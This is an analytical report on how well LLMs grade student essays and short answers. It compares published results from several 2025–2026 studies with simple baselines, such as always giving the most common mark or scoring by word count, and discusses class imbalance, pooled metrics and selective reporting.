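
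### 500 essays, six skills

The team split critical thinking into six subskills and marked each one from 0 ("Not Applicable") to 4 ("Exemplifying"). Four graduate students marked 50 essays each, and a second group of three marked 100 each. The usual threshold for Krippendorff's alpha between markers is 0.8, but the team lowered it to 0.6 because the work was exploratory. In the first group's final check, alpha ranged from 0.57 for using facts and opinions to 1.00 for synthesizing multiple sources. The second group had to match marks that the first group had already given, and their average QWK ranged from 0.69 for drawing conclusions to 0.87 for synthesizing sources.

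Trained people can therefore apply this rubric fairly consistently, at least on a small batch. Each essay then had a single marker, though, so the human–human error on the full set is unknown. The table gives the percentage of the 500 essays at each mark:

| Subskill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizing multiple sources | 57.4% | 33.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Evaluating evidence strength | 9.6% | 14.6% | 72.6% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
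| Using counterarguments | 46.2% | 22.6% | 12.4% | 15.4% | 3.4% |
| Using facts and opinions | 11.6% | 28.0% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 1.6% |
| Drawing conclusions | – | 13.2% | 59.8% | 22.6% | 4.4% |
| Using logical fallacies | 3.0% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 46.0% | 0.4% |

The imbalance differs by subskill. Most essays (91%) cited one source or none, so they had nothing to synthesize and got a 0 or a 1. On evidence strength, most students got a 2 for linking evidence to a conclusion without considering how strong the evidence was.

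### The overall results

The study compared GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and ModernBERT. The team prompted GPT-5 with either no examples or three marked essays per level, and fine-tuned the other two on human marks. ModernBERT is a small model for classifying text, with 149 million parameters to Llama's 8 billion. To counter the imbalance in marks, the team trained it with a method that gives extra weight to hard cases. The results are averages over five random splits of the essays, with 100 test essays in each.

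Peczuh and colleagues report no majority-class baseline, so the first two rows below are new calculations from their label counts. In the first row, every essay gets the most common level for the subskill, such as 0 for counterarguments and 3 for logical fallacies. In the second, every essay gets the level nearest the subskill's average, which is the lowest RMSE possible when every essay gets the same whole mark.

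| Grader | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | RMSE | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: commonest level | 0.527 | 0.358 | 0.458 | 1.208 | 0.44 |
| Constant: level nearest the average | 0.399 | 0.189 | 0.279 | 0.958 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.543 | 0.443 | 0.541 | 1.094 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5, with examples | 0.532 | 0.457 | 0.534 | 1.079 | 0.542 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.563 | 0.448 | 0.552 | 1.072 | 0.541 |
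| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.604 | 0.489 | 0.599 | 0.933 | 0.606 |

GPT-5 is only slightly more accurate than always giving the most common mark. Each test set has 600 marks (100 essays times six subskills), so its lead of 0.016 is about ten marks. With examples in the prompt, the lead shrinks to three marks.

GPT-5 and ModernBERT both have a higher (worse) RMSE than a grader that gives every essay the same mid-range mark. Only Llama's RMSE is lower, by 0.025, which is less than the 0.043 by which it varied between splits.

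GPT-5 did learn something from the essays. It does reasonably well on both accuracy and RMSE, while each constant grader does well on only one. The constant grader with the better RMSE gets only 40% of the marks exactly right, and the one with the better accuracy has an RMSE of 1.208. GPT-5's macro F1 is also 0.085 higher than that of the better constant grader. This is a modest result for a model that reads the whole essay and the rubric, and the paper's table on its own makes it look more impressive.

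### Pooling six skills flatters every grader

A constant grader should get an alpha of about zero, but the constant graders here get 0.44 and 0.42 because the table pools all six subskills and each grader gives different marks for different subskills. Essays usually score low on counterarguments and in the middle on evidence strength, so a grader can predict a lot from the subskill alone.

Macro F1 shows the same effect. A grader that gave a 2 on every subskill would have a pooled macro F1 of 0.10. Giving the most common level for each subskill raises this to 0.358, still without reading the essays. Pooling also raises the score because a level that is rare for one subskill can be common for another. Only 14 essays got a 3 for evidence strength, but 624 of the 3,000 marks in the pool are 3s, mostly from facts and opinions and from logical fallacies.

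Llama's scores are also higher when pooled. Its six separate macro F1 scores average 0.336, compared with 0.489 in the pooled table, and its six alphas average 0.44, compared with 0.606 pooled.

The alpha of 0.606 matters for the study's main conclusion. Peczuh and colleagues stress that Llama is the only model to pass 0.6, the threshold they had set for human markers. But the human markers had to reach that threshold on each subskill separately, and Llama does so on one of the six.

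### Skill by skill

The next table compares Llama on each measure with the best result from always giving the same mark. The human alpha comes from the first group's final check, which covered ten essays, so it is a rough guide.

| Subskill | Accuracy: constant | Accuracy: Llama | RMSE: constant | RMSE: Llama | Alpha: Llama | Alpha: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizing sources | 0.574 | 0.780 | 0.949 | 0.638 | 0.740 | 1.00 |
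| Evidence strength | 0.726 | 0.768 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.234 | 0.68 |
| Counterarguments | 0.462 | 0.471 | 1.228 | 1.408 | 0.315 | 0.70 |
| Facts and opinions | 0.344 | 0.487 | 1.073 | 0.958 | 0.555 | 0.57 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.382 | 0.75 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.460 | 0.503 | 0.915 | 0.967 | 0.411 | 0.79 |

Llama clearly succeeds at grading how well students synthesize sources. It gets about 21 more essays right per 100 than always giving the most common mark would, and its RMSE is a third lower. The paper's abstract attributes Llama's good results to levels that are easy to tell apart and to balanced marks. The marks for this skill are far from balanced, so the easily distinguished levels must explain most of Llama's success here. A 0 and a 1 differ in whether the student cited any source at all, which a model can usually detect.

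On evidence strength, Llama's accuracy is almost as high, at 0.768, but a grader that always gave a 2 would get 0.726. By reading the essays, Llama scored only about four more per 100 correctly. Peczuh and colleagues noticed this and write that the model always predicts the most common level here. "Nearly always" fits the numbers better, because Llama's alpha is 0.234 and a grader that always gave the same score would have an alpha of about zero.

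The accuracy figure still misled people. The education news site K-12 Dive reported evidence strength as one of the two subskills on which AI performed best, although by alpha it is the worst of the six. (Sherry Lachman, a co-author who runs the programme behind the study, told the site that AI was "not ready for prime time" for measuring all of these skills.)

Facts and opinions is the opposite case. Llama's accuracy there is only 0.487, its second lowest. But the marks are spread over several levels, so always giving the most common mark achieves only 0.344, and Llama's gain of 14 points is its second largest. Its alpha of 0.555 is also close to the first group of markers' 0.57, although the second group did much better on this skill, with an average QWK of 0.82. Choosing where to use this model by accuracy would wrongly favour evidence strength over facts and opinions.

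Counterarguments and logical fallacies are the worst cases. Llama's RMSE is higher than that of a grader that always gives the same mark, at 1.408 against 1.228 for counterarguments and 0.967 against 0.915 for logical fallacies. On counterarguments, Llama also gets only about one more essay per 100 exactly right. This is probably because nearly half the essays contain no counterargument and got a 0. A model that leans towards 0 makes errors of three or four levels on the essays with good counterarguments, and RMSE gives large errors extra weight.

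For logical fallacies, the team looked at errors made by a version of Llama that explained its marks. Its most common error was giving a 2 to essays that deserved a 3. One of these essays argued against the Electoral College and included solid facts, such as the 270 votes needed to win. The model gave too much weight to the student's complaints about fairness, which it treated as fallacies. The human markers had a list of fallacies to look for and the model did not, so the instructions may explain part of the gap between their scores.

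Llama probably relies more on the marked examples than on the rubric. When the team removed the level descriptions from its prompt, accuracy fell only from 0.604 to 0.591.

*Beyond the Score* (2025) also reports high accuracy with poor agreement. Llama 3 8B matched 77% of the marks on a set of TOEFL essays, with a QWK of 0.70. On essays from a Cambridge English exam it matched 66%, but QWK fell to 0.28. A QWK that low suggests that the models did little better than chance on the Cambridge essays, even if they didn't favour one band, as the paper infers from the small gap between accuracy and F1.

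### How far to trust the comparison

The constant graders in these tables have an unfair advantage because their levels are chosen using all 500 human marks. This hardly matters in the comparison with Llama, which was trained on 350 marked essays in each split. Choosing the levels from those 350 essays alone would nearly always give the same result, since even in the closest case (facts and opinions) the most common level leads the next by 172 essays to 140. The advantage matters more in the comparison with GPT-5, which had no information about which marks were most common.

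The test sets are also small, so Llama's lead of 4.2 points could be due to chance. The share of 2s for evidence strength is 72.6% over all 500 essays, but in a random 100 it would typically be about four points higher or lower. Averaging over five splits makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the splits draw on the same 500 essays. The results for counterarguments were especially unstable, with RMSE varying by 0.17 between splits.

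The constant grader's advantage is largest in the study's other experiment, which tested whether Llama could mark a skill it hadn't trained on. The six subskills form three pairs, and each time the team trained the model on two pairs and tested it on the third. Llama's accuracy on the three pairs was 0.564, 0.389 and 0.418, against 0.650, 0.403 and 0.529 for always giving the most common levels. But nobody knows the most common level for a new skill until someone has marked a batch. GPT-5 is a better comparison because it also had no marks for the skill, and its overall accuracy of 0.543 is well above Llama's 0.457. For a new rubric, a large model with a good prompt looks like a better choice than a small model trained to mark something else.

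GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 are both old models by now. Learning Commons' *Critical Thinking* (2026), an evaluator released in September, uses Claude Opus 5 to rate five similar subskills. It is still in early access, and its documentation gives no accuracy figures or label counts. It is therefore unclear whether the newer model does better on these skills than always giving the most common mark, though the developers could easily check.

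### A study that reports the baseline and falls below it

A few studies report the score a grader would get by always giving the most common mark. *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring* (2026) appeared in the National High School Journal of Science, so it probably had less expert scrutiny than a conference paper, but it handles class imbalance more carefully than much of the professional literature.

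The study uses 500 essays from PERSUADE, the large collection of American school essays that Peczuh and colleagues also used. Here the unit is a segment of an essay, such as a claim, a rebuttal or a piece of evidence. Trained raters had labelled each segment as ineffective, adequate or effective. Of the 5,099 segments, about 79% were labelled adequate, 17% effective and 4% ineffective.

DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model with about 685 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion, labelled the segments under three prompts. The plain prompt named the three labels without defining them. The second added the rubric. The third kept the rubric and added a hint that most segments are adequate, an instruction to prefer "Adequate" when in doubt, and extra rules for three of the segment types. A larger version of Qwen, with 72 billion parameters, labelled the segments only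 under the third prompt.

| Grader | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Adequate" | 0.790 | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | 0.376 | 0.500 | 0.302 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rubric | 0.298 | 0.497 | 0.270 | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rubric and hint | 0.576 | 0.498 | 0.367 | 0.182 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 0.435 | 0.447 | 0.340 | 0.151 |
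| Qwen2.5-7B, rubric | 0.522 | 0.450 | 0.379 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rubric and hint | 0.682 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, rubric and hint | 0.755 | 0.394 | 0.370 | – |

Every model was less accurate than the constant grader under every prompt. With the hint, all of them beat it on balanced accuracy and macro F1. Adding the rubric alone helped Qwen but hurt DeepSeek, whose accuracy fell to 30% and macro F1 dropped below the constant grader's. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek graded half a level too harshly on average, and the small Qwen about a third of a level too leniently.

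### Is accuracy below the baseline a fair failure?

The study argues that its models shouldn't have to reach the 79% accuracy of always giving the most common label. Two trained raters scored every segment independently and chose the same label only 71.8% of the time. Marking segments takes judgement, so a model can agree with one competent rater and still be wrong according to the final label. The study therefore treats about 72% as a natural ceiling. By that standard the small Qwen's 68% looks respectable, and a trained person might also fail to beat 79%.

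The ceiling is probably higher than 72%, though. When the first two raters disagreed, a third decided. If the third always sided with one of them, each of the first two would match the final label on average in 71.8% of cases plus half of the remaining 28.2%, or 86%. That is somewhat generous, because each rater's own label helped decide the final one, so a new rater would probably match it between 72% and 86% of the time. Always giving the most common mark scores 79%, in the middle of that range, so a person might or might not beat it. DeepSeek's 58% is clearly below the range, and the small Qwen's 68% is probably below it too.

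The models also trail people on agreement beyond chance. The two raters had a weighted kappa of 0.316, while no model got above 0.182. The raters' kappa is also low, partly because the labels are so unbalanced, but unreliable human labels don't explain a gap this large. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers shouldn't take human labels at face value. That is a good reason to improve the labels, but not to credit a model for disagreeing with them.

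Whether accuracy below the baseline matters depends on what the marks are for. With the hint, the small Qwen correctly identifies about 290 of the segments that are not adequate, all of which the constant grader gets wrong, but it mislabels about 850 adequate segments that the constant grader gets right. (Both numbers were calculated for this report from the study's rounded shares and recall figures.) Using the model only makes sense if spotting one strong or weak segment matters as much as mislabelling about three adequate ones. For marks that go on a student's record, it's hard to see why it would.

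The author replies that a feedback tool has to find the weak and strong segments, which a grader that always gives "Adequate" can't do. This is reasonable, but DeepSeek with the hint raised many false alarms. It caught 69% of the ineffective segments, and only 11% of the segments it labelled ineffective really were. With about 200 ineffective segments in the sample, it caught about 140 and raised more than 1,000 false alarms. Students would often read that an adequate paragraph had failed. The author doesn't recommend either model for stand-alone, high-stakes grading, and suggests that such a system might at most help a person who makes the final decision.

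### Telling the model how common each mark is

The hint in the third prompt raised accuracy by 20 points for DeepSeek and 25 for the small Qwen, compared with the plain prompt. To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, the author tested the parts separately on Qwen, using essays set aside for the purpose. Accuracy was 0.499 with the rubric alone, 0.580 with the extra rules added, 0.689 with only the statement about the distribution added, and 0.693 with both. The statement about the distribution therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain.

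The hint is an easy way to gain 19 points, and the study concludes that models need it. But it did not improve balanced accuracy, which went from 0.500 with the plain prompt to 0.498 with the hint for DeepSeek, and from 0.447 to 0.409 for Qwen. QWK hardly changed for either model. With the hint, the models labelled more segments "Adequate", which was usually right because most segments are adequate, but they got no better at telling good segments from bad ones. The hint did reduce errors of two levels, from 4.6% to 1.9% for DeepSeek, and it brought Qwen's average mark close to the human average. These are useful corrections to how the models use the scale.

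The larger Qwen had the best accuracy of any model in the study, at 0.755, but it followed the hint more closely than the small version and so behaved more like a grader that always gives the most common mark. It called only 88 of the 5,099 segments effective, against about 1,000 for the small version, and found just 3% of those that really were.

The author considers the objection that giving a model the distribution amounts to giving it the answers, and compares the hint to telling a human marker that most essays in a pile fall in the middle. The comparison is fair as long as the distribution comes from earlier students and the new ones are similar. But if a school had an unusually strong year, the hint would pull the marks for good work down towards last year's average. It would also carry over any tendency of the original markers to avoid the ends of the scale.

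Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 55 scripts of five short physics essays each. Without help, the models were harsher and more variable than the human markers. With example essays and their marks in the prompt, the models' average mark moved close to the human average, and their marks varied less than the human marks. But their ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking.

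As Yeadon and colleagues point out, a marker who gives the right set of marks to the wrong students has a perfect distribution but is useless. Unreliable human marks may partly explain the poor agreement on these essays, since no grader can agree well with an unreliable reference. The same kind of models did rank answers to structured physics questions in roughly the right order, with rank correlations above 0.6.

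GPT-5's results on critical thinking suggest that the choice of examples matters. Peczuh and colleagues aimed for the same number of examples at every level, so the examples did not show how common each level was. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.543 to 0.532, while alpha rose from 0.487 to 0.542. The hint had the opposite effect on Qwen, but GPT-5's result is preferable for most purposes.

### A word count as a tougher baseline

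A grader that always gives the same mark has a QWK of 0, so nearly any LLM beats it on that measure. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) uses a more demanding baseline that scores essays only by length.

They gave 18 open-weight models a rubric, but no examples, and had them grade 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had marked the essays from 1 to 6, and 372 of them got a 3. Always giving a 3 would therefore match 37% of the human marks exactly and come within one mark on 85% (again, this report's own calculation from the label counts). The models matched 36% to 49% exactly and came within one mark on 82% to 95%. The weakest models were no better than always giving a 3 on either measure, and the best was 12 percentage points ahead on exact matches.

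All the models bunched their marks in the middle, with 97% of their marks being 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters marked 6, and 2.15 to essays that the raters marked 1. The typical model matched the human mark on only 3% of the essays that people had marked 5 or 6. The models' mistakes also overlapped, so taking the median of several models' marks didn't help. On 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models were two or more marks out, and most of these were long essays that the models marked too low.

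For the length baseline, Rangel and Davalos used 100 essays with human marks to find the lengths at which marks tend to go up. They then marked the remaining essays by word count alone. This got a QWK of 0.688, while the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, got 0.604. That is a poor result for the models, since a word count doesn't measure whether an essay makes sense. However, human raters may give length more credit than it deserves, and students could easily exploit a grader that counted words. The models' marks also still correlate with the human marks among essays of similar length, so they capture something that word count misses.

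The team got its best results by averaging the marks of the three strongest models, adding a term for the essay's length, and setting cut-offs between the levels using the same 100 essays. In one version of the formula, a 610-word essay that all three models gave a 3 ended up with a 4, and the human mark was 5. The combination had a QWK of 0.758, similar to the 0.745 between human raters on this collection, and it mostly held up on topics not covered by the 100 essays.

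Rangel and Davalos conclude that a lack of calibration, rather than the capacity of the models, limits LLM graders. Their results only partly support this. Adjusting the cut-offs didn't improve the best single model, which had a QWK of 0.604 without adjustment, 0.538 after adjustment with 100 human-marked essays, and 0.601 with 400. One reason is that a model that returns whole numbers leaves few cut-offs to move. The average of three models did only a little better, at 0.621. Most of the improvement came from adding essay length, which provides new information about the essay rather than correcting how the model uses the scale.

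Stronger models also seem to do better without any calibration. On the first 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, with the same prompt as the other models. The test is very small, and the interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, so it could still be worse than the word count. A random 50 would also include only about four essays with a 5 or a 6, which is too few to tell whether the newest models still mark the best essays too low.

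A larger test suggests that frontier models still had this problem in the spring of 2026. A team led by the University of Cambridge had three AI systems, including the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT as of April 2026, grade more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems often marked down essays that human graders had put in the top band and marked up those ranked among the lowest. They matched the human degree band (a first, a 2:1 and so on) between 35% and 65% of the time. If half the essays had earned a 2:1, giving every essay a 2:1 would have matched the human band 50% of the time.

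## Pooled results: benchmarks and a meta-analysis

A model's result on one set of essays may depend as much on the essays as on the model. Pooling results from many studies helps separate the two effects, because it lets readers compare a model's performance across many questions and with other models on the same question.

Pooling can also mislead. When Peczuh and colleagues combined scores for six skills, graders that never read an essay appeared to agree with the human markers. Larger pools mix different exams, scales, models and prompts, so the average may not describe any of them.

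### 890 results on ten questions

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 QWK results from eight studies. Each result is for one model, in one configuration, on one question. All eight studies used the same ten short-answer questions from a Kaggle contest more than a decade ago. Five are about science and five about reading passages, and schoolchildren wrote the answers.

A plain average of the 890 would mostly reflect which team ran the most tests. Hardy used meta-regression instead, which estimates how much each feature of a question or model matters while holding the other features fixed. It starts by transforming every QWK:

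z = ½ × ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK))

This stretches the top of the scale, where results bunch together. On the new scale, going from 0.90 to 0.95 is as big a step as going from 0.40 to 0.65. The regression then explains each z as a sum:

z = effects of the question and model + adjustments for question, study, model and training method + leftover error

The effects include whether the question is about reading, how well human markers agreed on it, how large the model is and whether it is GPT-style. The adjustments, called random effects, account for the similarity between results from the same study. If one team's poor prompt lowers all its results, the adjustment for that study captures much of the drop. Hardy fitted six versions with different sets of adjustments, then refitted the most elaborate one with a Bayesian method.

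The most reliable finding is that models agree less with human markers on reading questions than on science questions. The reading effect is about −0.2 in every version, and its uncertainty interval never includes zero. A model with a QWK of 0.75 on science would have a QWK of about 0.64 on reading. The comparison uses five questions of each kind from one contest, so it may not hold for every reading test.

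### Are GPT-style models worse?

Hardy's main claim is that GPT-style models do worse than encoders. An encoder, such as BERT, takes in a whole text at once and can be trained to return a category. A GPT-style model, such as GPT-5, Llama or Qwen, produces text from left to right.

The 0.37 gap in the abstract is a regression coefficient, not a difference in QWK, and the QWK gap it implies depends on the starting value. If an encoder has a QWK of 0.75, the coefficient predicts about 0.52 for a GPT-style model, a gap of 0.23. Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of the coefficients but not their size.

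Even the direction of the GPT-style effect is uncertain. Its interval includes zero in four of the six ordinary versions of the analysis, but not in the Bayesian version. When Hardy removed two studies with known weaknesses and reran the analysis on the remaining 490 results, the interval included zero in eight of nine versions.

One objection to the pooled results is that many come from old models and weak prompts. Sivakumar and colleagues contributed 360 of the 890 results, all from prompting models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 without fine-tuning. These results had a median QWK of 0.45, compared with medians of 0.61 to 0.76 in the other seven studies. The newest OpenAI model in the pool is GPT-4.1 mini, which is several generations old.

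The two kinds of model were also set up differently. In Hardy's breakdown of the studies, about 570 results come from GPT-style models, and about 490 of those used prompting alone. The encoders were all fine-tuned on marked answers. Much of the apparent gap between GPT-style models and encoders could therefore be a gap between prompting and fine-tuning. The adjustment for training method is meant to account for this, but it relies on only about 80 results from fine-tuned GPT-style models.

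Weak prompts don't fully explain the poor results, though. Hardy compares results on a scale where human agreement is 0 and the contest's 2012 baseline program is −1. The best GPT-4 result from careful prompting is −1.52, well below that baseline. Whether the best models in 2026 still trail it is an open question, but it is easy to test because the ten questions are public.

More recently, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, fine-tuned GPT-style models on six collections of short answers, including these ten questions. Their results can't be added to the pool because they reported macro F1, which can't be converted to QWK without the confusion matrices.

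### Easy for people, hard for models

For the seventh question, students read a story and name one character trait of a girl called Rose, with a detail that supports it. The trait earns one point and the detail another, but a student who doesn't name a trait gets nothing. Human graders agree almost perfectly on this question, with a QWK of 0.968. The best model in Hardy's comparison reached 0.734, and GPT-4 reached 0.495.

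Many children wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "caring for her sister". Human markers saw that these are an emotion and an action, not lasting traits, but the models often gave credit anyway. Hardy informally tested giving the models the whole story, adding more detailed instructions on this point and letting them reason, and reports little change.

Across all ten questions, the regression estimate for the link between human agreement and LLM agreement is 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. That interval is too wide to rule out a moderate link, but the seventh question shows that high human agreement doesn't guarantee an easy task for a model. So a school can't pick questions for automatic marking by looking for the ones its teachers agree on.

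### The results that papers leave out

Hardy searched for every paper that tested a pretrained model on these ten questions and found 75. About 65 didn't report QWK, the accepted metric for this dataset, or didn't report results for all ten questions. Hardy's counts are slightly inconsistent from one step to the next, but the proportion is clear. Some papers relied on accuracy, which Hardy says is easily inflated when marks are this unbalanced, and some invented a metric.

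None of the papers that reported only some of the questions included the questions that had produced low scores in studies that reported more openly. Hardy concludes that researchers are "shielding null or 'bad' results".

Hardy's charge is serious, and part of it is well supported. Macro F1 is a reasonable choice for unbalanced marks, so using another metric isn't suspicious in itself, and a small budget might explain testing four questions instead of ten. But neither reason explains why the omitted questions would always be the hard ones. Hardy chose not to name the excluded papers, so readers can't check the pattern without repeating the search. If Hardy is right, the published results on these questions are too optimistic as a whole, and the eight pooled studies were reported more honestly than the rest.

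### One story with two scores

Hardy's paper also includes an example of a score that changed with a student's stated race. On May 1, 2024, Hardy asked ChatGPT to mark a third-grader's story about an astronaut from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and punctuation. Hardy used two prompts that were identical except that one described the writer as a White student and the other as a Black student. ChatGPT gave the story a 1 with the first prompt and a 0 with the second. Its feedback mentioned "several" errors in the first case and "numerous" errors in the second.

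This shows that a teacher who pasted in that prompt could have received a different mark for the same work. It doesn't show that race caused the difference, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same prompt. If the model gave this story a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, whatever the student's race, one run of each prompt would produce this exact result one time in four. To measure the effect of race, Hardy would have needed to run each prompt many times, as later tests of group differences have done.

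Hardy repeated a related experiment on lesson planning, with 69 individual education plans. An AI assistant recommended small-group or one-to-one teaching in 81% of the plans for White students and 28% of those for Black students. That is much stronger evidence of bias, but it concerns planning, not marking.

### Fourteen datasets and one average

In *S-GRADES*, Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026) ran the same three models on 14 collections of essays and short answers, so differences between research teams don't affect the comparison. The models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, are all old by now. The team tried six prompting strategies, and the best usually combined marked examples with general scoring rules.

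QWK on the essays ranged from 0.10 to 0.96. The average was about 0.42 to 0.43 for essays and 0.34 to 0.43 for short answers, depending on the model. Seuti and Ray Choudhury conclude that short answers are harder to grade.

Much of that conclusion comes from one dataset, ASAP-AES, the essay collection from the 2012 Kaggle contest. GPT-4o mini had a QWK between 0.915 and 0.954 on it under every strategy. The dataset combines eight essay tasks with very different scales, including two from 0 to 3, one from 0 to 30 and one from 0 to 60.

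If the reported figure is a single QWK across all eight tasks, as it appears to be, a grader could do very well just by knowing which scale each essay is marked on. Suppose that each task has the same number of essays, that the human marks average the midpoint of the scale, and that their standard deviation is a sixth of the scale's range. A grader that gave every essay the midpoint for its task, without reading it, would have a mean squared error of about 16. The variances of the human marks and the grader's marks would be about 105 and 89, so QWK would be 1 − 16/194, or 0.92, which is about what GPT-4o mini got.

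Two other results fit this explanation. GPT-4o mini's QWK was never far above 0.10 on ASAP++, which builds on the same essays but uses one scale from 0 to 6. Llama's QWK on ASAP-AES fell by 96% when the team gave it marked examples from a different essay collection, scored from 0 to 6. That would make sense if Llama had applied the examples' scale to all eight tasks, but Gemini's QWK rose by 9% with the same examples.

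Without ASAP-AES, average QWK is lower on essays than on short answers, at least for Gemini. With ASAP-AES included, Gemini averaged 0.433 on both. Every model had a QWK above 0.75 on ASAP-AES, so if the six essay collections count equally, Gemini's average on the other five was at most 0.37.

A plain average also gives small collections the same weight as those with thousands of answers. One computer science set has 35 test answers spread over five questions, one of which has only three. On a set of 198 engineering answers, Gemini's QWK rose from −0.20 to 0.26 when the prompt used scoring principles instead of examples.

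### A contest on German science answers

In July 2026, the BEA workshop on language technology in education published the results of a contest on scoring German short answers. Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how they set it up in *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*. Every team received the same answers and a written rubric for each question. Some tracks used three levels (correct, partially correct, incorrect) and others used two. Some tested new answers to questions the teams had seen in training, and others tested new questions. The official rankings used QWK.

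The data covered 7,899 answers to 78 questions in science and mathematics, according to *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*, a post by the company Netresearch. Its research team came second on three of the four tracks and third on the other. IWM-DKM, which came first on all four, fine-tuned Qwen models, rewrote the rubrics as checklists and decision trees, and had several models vote. Netresearch's team trailed IWM-DKM by only 0.006 to 0.017, a gap too small to say much about whose method is better.

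The RETUYT-INCO team came fourth on both two-level tracks. Its QWK was 0.674 on familiar questions and 0.49 on new ones, according to the team's abstract in the *Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP for Building Educational Applications* (2026). The team ranked the same with a much lower score, which suggests that new questions were harder for everyone. Gombert and colleagues call new questions a central challenge.

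Two Wizwand leaderboard pages, *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 3 (Unseen Answers) 2026* (2026) and *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 4 (Unseen Questions) 2026* (2026), allow a comparison with a simple baseline. The baseline is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on counts of short text fragments. The top scores match RETUYT-INCO's official results, so the figures presumably come from that team.

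| Grader | QWK, familiar questions | Weighted F1, familiar questions | QWK, new questions | Weighted F1, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-fragment classifier | 0.520 | 0.806 | 0.341 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | 0.598 | 0.835 | 0.490 | 0.789 |
| Prompts that an LLM wrote from marked examples | 0.674 | 0.863 | – | – |

On familiar questions, Gemini with a plain prompt was only slightly better than a classifier that ignores word meaning. Its lead was larger on new questions, because the classifier had no marked answers to those questions to learn from. The classifier clearly failed on new questions when measured by QWK, but its weighted F1 there was 0.736, and all the graders scored reasonably well on that metric.

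The pages list no label counts, but QWK and weighted F1 together give a good idea of how the labels are split. With only two levels, QWK is the same as ordinary kappa, which is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Weighted F1 is usually close to accuracy for a grader that uses both levels, so Gemini's agreement on new questions was about 0.79. With a kappa of 0.49, the formula gives a chance agreement of about 0.59. Two graders would agree that often by chance if each put 71% of the answers at the same level. The same calculation gives 70% to 73% for the other rows of the table.

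Always giving the more common mark would probably be right for about 71% of the answers. On new questions, Gemini scored about 8 points higher than that, and the text-fragment classifier scored 2 or 3 points higher.

The contest results are also relevant to Hardy's claim about GPT-style models. The winner and Netresearch's team both fine-tuned Qwen, which is GPT-style. On a trial set, Netresearch's model reached a QWK of 0.769, against 0.748 for Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt. Another team used open models with simple prompts and no examples, and called the models "at best middling graders". The ASLAN team found that, on familiar questions, comparing new answers with marked ones worked better than using an LLM. Fine-tuning seems to matter more than the type of model, though a good prompt now works almost as well.

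Sun and colleagues warn that their results on *ALICE*, the larger German collection, can't be compared directly with those published for its previous release, which has nearly the same name, because they added answers and divided the questions differently.

### An accuracy of 0.65 and a QWK of 0.16

In *Beyond the Score*, Karim, Wang and Yuan fine-tuned open models to sort essays into low, medium and high bands. On Cambridge essays, the smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, had an accuracy of 0.65, an F1 of 0.62 and a QWK of 0.16. The researchers took the small gap between accuracy and F1 as confirmation that their models don't over-predict a single band.

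We can't tell whether the gap confirms this, because only macro F1 would fall sharply if the model neglected a small band, and the paper doesn't specify which F1 it reports. It also doesn't give the number of essays in each band, although it describes its cut-offs as balancing the three.

If the bands were balanced, macro and weighted F1 would be the same, but a QWK of 0.16 would be very strange. The model got 35 of every 100 essays wrong, and at least 22 of those would have to be wrong by two bands, with top essays marked low or weak ones marked high. A sensible grader wouldn't make that many two-band errors, so the bands were probably far from balanced.

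An invented set of 100 essays shows what may have happened:

| Human band | Essays | Model says low | Model says medium | Model says high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 70 | 0 | 57 | 13 |
| High | 26 | 0 | 18 | 8 |

This grid reproduces all three of the published numbers if the F1 is weighted:

| Grader | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "medium" | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0 |
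| Invented model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The invented model labels 79 essays medium, and correctly labels 8 of the 26 high ones and none of the low ones. It is less accurate than always saying "medium", but its accuracy and weighted F1 differ by only 0.03. So a small gap can't rule out a model that heavily favors one band. The real grid may look different, and a macro F1 of 0.62 would be more encouraging, but the published numbers don't justify the reassurance.

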